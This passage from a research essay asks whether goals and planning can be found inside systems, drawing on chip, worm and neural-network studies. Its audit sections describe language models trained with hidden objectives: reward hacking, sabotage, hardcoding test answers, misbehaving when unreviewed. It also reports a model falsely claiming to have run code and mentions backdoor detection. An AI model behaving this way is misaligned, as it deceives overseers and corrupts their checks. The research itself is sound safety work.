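Agents are likely to break this assumption. A firm that sets its price in response to conditions in 19 markets has a decision rule with 19 direct causes. Such a rule can respond to one condition only when the other 18 all hold. That happens in one of the 262,144 possible combinations of those 18, so 50 random trials would almost certainly miss it. More generally, results in cryptography show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, nobody can feasibly discover certain properties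 of a network by inspecting it.

These counts are all for an experimenter who has already chosen the right variables. There are about 51.7 trillion ways to sort 20 low-level variables into groups, and each grouping gives a different set of candidate higher-level variables. Méloux and colleagues faced a version of this problem even in networks with no more than five neurons in each hidden layer, where they had to ignore circuits that used 70 per cent or more of the network because there were too many to list.

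## Near-complete access in practice: a microprocessor and a worm

Researchers have come close to complete access with two real systems. One is a 1970s computer chip, simulated so exactly that an experimenter can read and set every transistor. The other is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose 302 neurons and their connections have been mapped. The researchers wanted to know what the parts do and how they work together, and were not looking for an agent. Their results are still relevant, because finding a planner or a stored goal would also require working out what some group of parts does.

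### A chip treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. The Visual6502 team had removed the casing from real chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is deterministic and accurate enough to run the original games.

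Engineers describe the chip as a hierarchy. At the top level, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether any of the methods would lead toward this description.

They used three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Each ran for ten seconds because the simulation was slow, and without a player because nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that handles the joystick.

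In their first test of cause and effect, Jonas and Kording imitated brain lesions. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition. One of them may matter to Donkey Kong only because that game needs a certain operation while starting up. The instructions that make the game Donkey Kong are stored in memory, outside the processor.

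The other methods relied on observing the chip. One used tuning curves, which plot a cell's activity against some feature of the world. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. The five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting brightness. Their activity probably varied with brightness because both the brightness and what the chip is doing change between stages of the game.

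Correlations were just as hard to interpret. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, but treating them all as independent gave badly wrong predictions of how often many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and hoped that it would reveal how the neurons interact. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation.

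Granger causality tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal, beyond what the second signal's own past provides. A signal can pass this test without being a cause, as a barometer's readings help predict storms but don't cause them. Applied to five regions of the chip, the method correctly identified the influence of the instruction decoder on the status bits and of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. It also falsely indicated an influence between two independent parts of the decoder, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

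Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarize the activity of all the transistors as combinations of six underlying signals. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but the researchers found them by comparing the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they already knew. An observer without that list would have had the six signals without knowing what they corresponded to.

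### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a chip. Evolution produced the brain, its cells are far more varied, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, no noise and clear modules. Other differences may make some methods work better on a brain. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarize a brain. If it can't, a method that fails to find the chip's hierarchy might still find whatever organization a brain has. A processor is also built to run any program, so its parts have little to do with any particular behaviour, whereas destroying a single neuron in *C. elegans* can noticeably change what the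 worm does.

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that ten seconds of a game with no player hardly count as behaviour. They think the researchers could not have explained the chip even with a recording of a whole game and better algorithms, because the recording would contain endless patterns and they had no hypothesis about which ones mattered. They think an engineer copying the machine would first study what the game requires, such as where characters appear on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, before asking how the chip meets those requirements.

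Their best example of this approach is hearing in barn owls. An owl in the dark can locate a sound by the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this, in which signals from the two ears travel along delay lines to detectors that respond when both arrive together. Later experiments largely confirmed that barn owls have such a circuit. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so a researcher who knows the task knows what to look for but still has to find out which mechanism the animal uses.

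Studying the games would probably have helped less with the chip than Krakauer and colleagues suggest, since the chip fetches and decodes instructions the same way in every game. Controlling the program would have helped more. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been easier to interpret if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. An experimenter with full access can run any program on the chip, but Jonas and Kording kept to the games because neuroscientists have no comparable control over an animal. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish a limit on what full access can reveal. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with current approaches.

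### Better interventions

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, studied the same chip but measured each transistor's effects on the others instead of on the games. At 320 moments, they disturbed each transistor that had a distinct pattern of activity and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In the first stretch of recording, only about 300 of 36,000 ordered pairs of transistors had a causal link.

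The links also changed from moment to moment. Disturbing transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip at one moment, but few or almost no other transistors at two earlier moments. Another transistor had no effect at the moment tested, even though it was wired to others. A causal graph drawn from a single moment would miss many links, so exhaustive procedures like Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 take more work.

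Wang and Kording then trained a neural network to recognize causal pairs from ordinary recordings, using the disturbances only as the answer key. They trained it on one half of the chip and tested it on the other half at different times. It scored 0.48 on average precision, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.01. Correlation and Granger causality each scored 0.13. The network did about as well on the two games it had not trained on. Such a network is useful when experiments are impossible, but an observer with full access can get the answer key directly. The answer key contains only the causal links. Wang and Kording could explain the wide reach of transistor 452 because they also knew that one of its targets connects to the chip's clock.

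Another improvement is to damage several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested this on a small network that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. When they removed neurons one at a time, a neuron labelled 0 seemed almost irrelevant. But when they removed connections one at a time, the most damaging loss was the connection from neuron 0 back to itself. Removing the whole neuron also removes this connection, so the two results seem to conflict. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the most important contributions came from connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other. Presumably neuron 0 does more harm when it can't inhibit itself than when it is absent.

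To deal with such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among contributors. Suppose either of two parts is enough for a network to score 100 points. Removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so single lesions make both parts look unimportant. The Shapley value averages each part's effect over every order of removal. Whichever part is removed second lowers the score by 100 points, so each part gets an average of 50. Because the number of combinations doubles with each added part, they sampled 1,000 orders. Neuron 0 now ranked first, and they traced its importance to the same self-connection.

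Of these experiments, this one comes closest to examining an agent, since the network was selected for scoring points. But Fakhar and Hilgetag also chose the score as the measure of each part's contribution. If they had chosen how long the network survived, or how often it moved left, they would have ranked the parts by their contribution to that instead. The method shows which parts matter for a goal the experimenter has already named.

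### The worm's wiring and its signals

*C. elegans* has been a test case for whole-brain research since the 1980s, when biologists traced most of its connections in electron micrographs. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which set out to complete the diagram, says that wiring alone might not be enough to understand a nervous system, though it is probably necessary. Emmons had complete diagrams of both adult sexes, including muscles, for *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (2024). An analysis divided the network into ten communities that roughly match broad categories of behaviour, but Emmons still describes the functions of many neurons as unknown.

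A wiring diagram often leaves open whether a connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured this by intervention. They engineered worms whose neurons glowed when active and could be switched on with light. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the head for a fraction of a second and recorded how the others responded. They repeated this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms.

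The atlas covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, about 6 per cent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Randi and colleagues tested separately for the absence of an effect, and many pairs passed neither test, so the remaining pairs cannot all be counted as unconnected.

To predict responses from the anatomy, they simulated the network using the number of synapses between neurons, the likely sign of each connection and common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the predictions were less accurate than using the same average response everywhere (R² was below 0). Many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no effect, and some pairs responded strongly although the model predicted almost nothing.

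Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has few, weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it activated three types of neuron that should have stayed quiet according to the model. In mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this kind of release, the responses were weak or absent. A search for other pairs of neurons that showed a response in normal worms but not in the mutants found 53 candidates for this kind of signaling.

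*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a later model that allows connections only where the worm has synapses but learns their strengths from the stimulation data. The accuracy of its predictions for new animals was 92 per cent of the reproducibility of the responses themselves, and adding other connections did not improve it. With a shuffled wiring diagram, the model did much worse. Randi and colleagues had also fitted strengths to their data, under simpler assumptions, but the match had remained poor. The newer result suggests that the wiring diagram is more informative than it first seemed, once experiments have supplied the strengths. It does not rule out chemical signals outside the synapses, because a model can predict a response correctly while sending the signal by the wrong route, and the evidence from the mutants is about the route.

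This is still well short of full access. The atlas records calcium in each neuron, an indirect sign of activity, and the experimenters stimulated only one neuron at a time. They also couldn't return a worm to an earlier state. The same stimulation often produced different responses, and without exact reruns they couldn't fully separate the effects of a worm's internal state and history from differences between animals.

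### From responses to functions

Stimulating a neuron called AVJR activated another called AVDR, which led Randi and colleagues to suggest that AVJ neurons help to coordinate backward movement. The atlas alone could not support this inference, which also relied on earlier studies of behaving worms that had linked AVD neurons to backing away from a stimulus. Similarly, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites experiments with light that identified neurons controlling the rhythm of the worm's movement. The function of those neurons is known because researchers related them to the worm's behavior.

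Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers also need to know what a behaviour does for an animal in its natural habitat. Some fish sense their surroundings through weak electric fields they produce. Experimenters used to distort the field around the whole body, which the fish treated as a signal from another fish. Prey distorts only a small patch of the field. When experimenters began to imitate these smaller distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed. They could have applied this stimulus all along, but they needed to study how the fish hunts to know to try it.

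For the chip, the equivalent knowledge comes from its designers. An electrical engineering student knows what an adder is, why a processor needs one and several ways to build it. Someone ingenious enough might work all this out from the transistors, but they would still have to come up with the idea of binary addition and test whether a group of transistors performs it. In both cases, the extra knowledge gave researchers hypotheses they could test by experiment.

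### Simulating the whole animal

One response to these gaps is to simulate a worm in software, where every variable is accessible. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes activating neurons one at a time and in groups, recording the responses throughout the nervous system, and building a simulation from the results. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* is optimistic about the goal but acknowledges that more than 25 years of attempts have had little success.

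*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons involved in movement and stimulates them one at a time, for comparison with Randi and colleagues' map. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forward. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) models the nervous system together with the mechanics of the body to identify pathways from sensation to movement. *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can make scientific discoveries, includes six problems about simulated worm circuits. The AI system has close to full access to these circuits: it can inspect the wiring, inject current into neurons, cut connections and change their strengths.

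An experimenter can rerun a simulated circuit exactly and change any number in it, but will find only the mechanisms that its builders included, which may not be all the mechanisms in the animal. If the builders left out chemical signals like those from RID, no experiment on the simulation will reveal them.

### What carries over to agents

Jonas and Kording's failure to recover the chip's organization is not evidence that an agent would be undetectable. They were looking for a mechanism, and people recognize one another as agents without understanding how brains work. Kenton and colleagues' test also requires changing what a system's actions achieve, which neither study did. The chip had no player to respond to, and Randi and colleagues had immobilized the worms, so the experiments could not show whether a worm would change its behaviour if turning toward food began to move it away from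 the food.

The difficulty of locating a function does carry over to finding an agent. Suppose the Atari console ran a chess program instead of Donkey Kong. The processor would have the same transistors and wiring, and forcing the transistors on one at a time would again show that many are necessary for the program to run. The instructions and the position stored in memory would make the system a chess player. An observer who counted only the processor as the system would leave them out, and one who included the memory would still have to recognize that certain numbers stood for a chess position and others for the value of a move.

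A simulated worm with a body could at least undergo the test that the immobilized worms could not. Peking University describes BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that connects a simulated nervous system to a body with 96 muscles in a three-dimensional environment, so the worm's movements affect what it senses next. An experimenter could reverse the effect of the muscles that turn the worm and see whether it learned to compensate. But the model has simplified senses, and it could learn only if its builders had given it a way to learn. If it failed to adapt, the experimenter would not know whether a real worm would also fail.

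## Searching for goals that experimenters put there

Nobody can check a claim to have found a bacterium's goal, because there is no independent record of what its goals are. Several research groups have avoided this problem by training neural networks toward something they chose, then testing whether a method, or a person who hasn't been told what it is, can recover it. The researchers have nearly full access to these networks, including their activations, which are the numbers a network computes while processing an input.

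### Reading a task from the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tried a very simple version. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two bell-shaped clusters of points, but the clusters had different means and variances in each task. The researchers then used linear and non-linear probes to try to identify each network's task from its finished weights. Both kinds of probe did no better than guessing.

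Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. They argue that many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal, so most pairs of goals cannot be distinguished in the weights. They acknowledge that the probes might be at fault, but note that both kinds of probe failed in the same way.

A simpler explanation is that raw weights are a poor input for a probe. In a network with a hidden layer of ten neurons, swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not what the network does. The ten neurons can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orders. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) and *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) both describe this equivalence as a major difficulty in learning from weights.

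In a linear network, signs cause a similar problem. A neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 6 times the input to the output, and so does a neuron with weights of −2 and −3. Training usually starts from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive, so each of these weights will end up positive in about half the networks, whichever task they learned. A linear probe multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds up the results, which average zero for both tasks. A non-linear probe could avoid the problem by multiplying incoming weights by outgoing ones, but it would have to learn to do this from at most 1,000 examples.

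The two tasks may also have been too similar to require the networks to learn different things, even though their means and variances differed. For example, a network that separates clusters centred on −1 and 1 with a boundary at 0 will also separate clusters centred on −2 and 2. An observer with full access could check by giving each network points from both tasks and seeing which it sorts correctly. *What Linear Probes Miss* describes methods that identify networks by their responses to chosen inputs, since these responses do not depend on the order of the neurons.

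Other researchers have had more success with weights. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* cites earlier work that predicted a network's properties from its weights, such as which dataset it was trained on. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for backdoors, which make a network behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. They selected the most informative weights, subtracted the weights of a reference model and aligned the networks with one another. A classifier trained on many clean and tampered networks then worked "remarkably well" across many benchmarks, without seeing any input that contained a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same approach, which scores each weight by how well it alone separates clean from tampered networks.

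Neither a backdoor nor sorting points into clusters is a goal. A linear network computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. It takes no actions whose effects could matter to it, and once its weights are frozen it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test. Successful probes would have revealed which data each network was trained on, so their failure is weak evidence about whether an agent's goal leaves a trace in its weights.

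Rajcic and Søgaard also make two points that do not depend on the experiment. Two systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may miss the goal in the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An observer who examined only the mouse's brain would find a search for yellow things and would have to look at the maze to learn that the yellow thing is cheese.

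### Sparse and dense rewards

The mechanistic work that Rajcic and Søgaard were criticizing is by Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Xu and Rivera compared policies that are nearly the best possible for two kinds of randomly generated reward. A dense reward gives every state a value, while a sparse reward gives a value to only a few. They reasoned that sparse rewards require more foresight, since the nearest reward may be many steps away. Their measure of a policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely it is to arise from a sparse reward than from a dense one. If both kinds are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

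G(π) = P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense) = P(sparse | π) / (1 − P(sparse | π)).

Computing the right-hand side requires only a classifier that estimates the probability that a policy came from a sparse reward. An estimate of 80 per cent, for example, gives a G of 4.

Xu and Rivera first tried an easier comparison, between reward-seeking policies and random ones, in 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was that reward-seeking policies stayed in the same state less often. The same clues weren't enough to separate sparse from dense rewards. A more elaborate classifier did separate them in a simulated taxi game. But when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of the taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops, the classifier's ratings stayed about the same, even though the taxi should have looked much less goal-directed. They took this as strong evidence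 that the classifier was measuring something else, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was.

For language models, Xu and Rivera studied training signals instead of rewards. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others more sparsely, on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier learned to tell the three kinds of copy apart from their activations. On copies trained on a different set of problems, it ranked the three kinds correctly, and they report an accuracy of more than 70 per cent. It also classified a model trained by direct preference optimization, which gives one signal per text, as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

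The labels "sparse" and "dense" refer to how many tokens per text each copy was corrected on during training. All the copies were learning to predict solutions to mathematics problems, and none received a different goal. A copy corrected on one token per text gets far less feedback than one corrected on every token, so the classifier may have detected how much each copy had changed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process, and that they had no independent way to establish which models were goal-directed.

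### Audits of language models

Marks and colleagues ran a more relevant test in 2025. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams of people to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is judged. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

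A team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a version in which AI agents replace the human teams, so that researchers can repeat the audit.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the test to many models. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble goals, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached. Others are habits, such as flattery and inventing citations. The models rarely admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

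With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. In this method, a second AI system wrote many varied pieces of text, and the audited model continued them.

The value of internal access depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Among the models that resisted questioning less strongly, tools that read or modified activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For those that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. Among the more resistant models, adding these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

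Extra access can lower the success rate because the agent has to choose what to investigate. One tool, which altered activations to make the models more honest, often led them to admit to misconduct they had not been trained for, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into components that people can often interpret, showed components related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and did not identify the behaviour.

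The same tool did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, but the best prompt-based methods succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped find this behaviour, probably in part because several recorded activations only on 50 general-purpose prompts. An observer can read every activation and still miss a behaviour that the inputs don't trigger. A method that made the model write the user's side of the conversation succeeded in 15 and 14 of 16 audits of two models with this behaviour, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic.

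These rates depend on the auditing agent as well as the tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Internal access was much more useful to auditors who also had a copy of the model from before the researchers changed it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the old and new versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the planted material. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

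δ = h(after) − h(before),

where h is the list of activations in the middle layer. They then used the model itself to translate δ into related words. They also added a multiple of δ to the new model's activations while it answered everyday questions, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its δ translated into words such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began describing a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

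An AI agent then tried to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. A second AI system graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required identifying the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Results from δ, plus five prompts of its own | 91% | 30% |
| Results from δ only | 82% | 24% |
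| Chat only, with up to 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |

The differences contain information that is hard to get by talking to the model, but little of it concerns goals. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts, such as incorrect advice about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, and six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. Only the cat-loving model had a planted preference.

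Secret words also allow a precise check on tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Such a tool might seem to work while only paraphrasing the text the model is reading, without using the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this by comparing models with different secret words as they read identical text. The tool named a model's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. The tool had been trained on the original model and didn't need retraining for the altered copies.

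### Audits from behaviour alone

An auditor who can't see a model's internals can still do well if the model doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sabotage the company's work, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the five models in about 2,100 simulated conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly. For each model he estimated the probability that it was a saboteur, giving more than 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and less than 50 per cent for each harmless model.

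The automated agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage in the other two, but averaging thousands of conversations hid this evidence. All five models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The human auditor succeeded by reading the most suspicious conversations. The human and the agent had the same record of behaviour, and the result depended on how they summarized it.

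### Testing what a model learns easily

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a more invasive method. They train a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable weights to change. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, a small change should be enough to bring it out everywhere. They compare the result with unrestricted training:

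R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p of the weights) / (behaviour score after training all of them).

Experimenters built five models that each misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a matching control model without the hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack brought out the behaviour about equally often in the models and their controls. After training with 5 per cent of the weights, all five models showed the behaviour more strongly than their controls. The auditor didn't need to know what triggered the behaviour.

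The difference between the two models disappears if the share of weights is too small, because neither learns anything, or too large, because both learn the behaviour. The method also separated seven of Sheshadri and colleagues' models from the model they were based on, using examples related to the hidden behaviour that did not match it exactly.

Without a control model, the auditor can compare how easily one model learns several different behaviours. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully with 5 per cent of the weights as with all of them, but did not learn the other behaviours nearly as well. The exception was a model that left long tasks unfinished. The method can test only for behaviours that the auditor has thought of, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

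### From planted goals to unplanted ones

A planted goal gives researchers a known answer, so they can measure how often a method misses it. To measure false alarms, they also need models with nothing to find. False alarms matter as much as misses to an observer who doesn't know whether a system contains an agent. Treutlein and colleagues included two such models, and Kane and colleagues used controls throughout. In *AuditBench*, every model has a planted behaviour and the investigating agent always makes ten guesses, so the success rates do not show how often it would report a hidden goal in an ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original Llama model has its own quirks, so the investigating agent may find a real problem and have it marked wrong.

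Planted goals may be unusually easy to detect because the training that creates them is narrow. In Minder and colleagues' models, the difference δ improved predictions of the planted material, but in two of the three models they examined, it made predictions of ordinary text worse. They interpret this as overfitting, in which the model learned to keep one subject slightly active all the time because every training example concerned it. The traces became much weaker when the training data was more varied, and the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. The 91 per cent success rate may therefore not apply to a goal that forms gradually during general training.

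An unplanted goal could also be easier to find in some respects. If it guided most of what a system did, it would affect the system's behaviour almost everywhere, whereas some of the behaviours planted in *AuditBench* appear only in particular circumstances. Nobody has a collection of confirmed unplanted goals to compare with planted ones.

Comparing versions of a model is also less informative when nobody knows when a goal appeared. Developers who saved copies throughout training could compare any two, but the difference would include everything else the model learned in between.

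The answer key is also uncertain, because it records what the researchers trained a model to do, which may differ from what the model pursues. The program that ignored the moved coin had been trained to collect coins, so an answer key based on its training would have listed "collect coins" as its goal. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that their models display the intended behaviours, but a model that flatters people might be seeking approval or just have a habit of praising them. An auditor who guessed "it flatters users" would be marked correct in either case.

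Kane and colleagues report some of the few results on behaviour that nobody planted. Gemma 3, a language model from Google, tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training it to do so openly took changes to fewer weights than in two comparison models. Qwen3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered these claims, but the researchers' own test prompts had not. With 5 per cent of the weights, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code, and 0.00 for two behaviours the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

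This suggests that the method can detect tendencies that nobody deliberately planted. In both cases, however, other researchers had already discovered the behaviour, so the experiments only confirmed known tendencies. They also do not show whether a goal causes the behaviour. Qwen might claim to have run code because it is trying to satisfy the user or because it is imitating how programmers write, and it could learn the behaviour equally easily either way.

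## Reverse engineering networks that learned to plan

A network can learn to plan without anyone programming it to. Researchers choose a game and a reward, but the trained weights determine how the network picks its moves. To find out whether it plans, researchers have to work out what those weights do.

The most thoroughly studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the level unsolvable. Playing well usually requires looking many moves ahead.

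### A network that played better with time to think

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one move to the next. It learned from rewards alone, with no simulator of the game and no built-in search routine. Yet it solved more levels when the researchers showed it the opening position several times before letting it move. A planner would also benefit from this extra time.

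Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and released it for others to study. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that six extra steps of thinking time raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without the extra steps, the network often walked in circles before pushing anything. Their post about this work, *Pacing Outside the Box*, reports that 75 per cent of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared when the network had time to think. The network had apparently learned to pace to get more computation. One commenter asked whether it used the time to search or only to extract more complicated features from the current position, as a deeper network would. Both would improve its play, so the success rate couldn't show which one it was doing.

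In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network's internals. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Before training any probes, they guessed that a plan might specify, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never".

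They collected 3,000 games and trained probes to predict both pieces of information for every square. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes that used only the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and some changed after running into an obstacle. Bush and colleagues compared this to a search that works from both ends at once. They also steered the network's play by editing the plans inside it.

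### Probes that predict without steering

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although the task requires no planning.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues measured prediction and causal influence separately. After training a probe, they changed the network's activations just enough to make the probe predict something else, then checked whether the network's actions changed to match. The prediction scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both false alarms and misses.

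| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that had the intended effect | In the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will get the next box | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column counts an edit as successful if the researchers could induce any of the alternatives. For boxes, they excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box, because edits tend not to induce those.

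The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the player's direction but had even less influence, so prediction scores are a poor guide to which information the network acts on. A weak effect is also hard to interpret. The researchers edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the board still contained the old plan, and the contradiction may have disrupted the network.

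### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand:

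| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future movements of boxes | 20 |
| Future movements of the player | 10 |
| Movements in several directions combined | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the player | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. Suppose a box stands on the first square of an empty corridor and its target is the fifth square. The player has to push the box right four times, so the finished plan consists of high numbers on squares 1 to 4 of a channel for pushing right. The network builds this plan from both ends. Some weights respond to the picture of the box and mark square 1, while others respond to the picture of the target and mark square 4.

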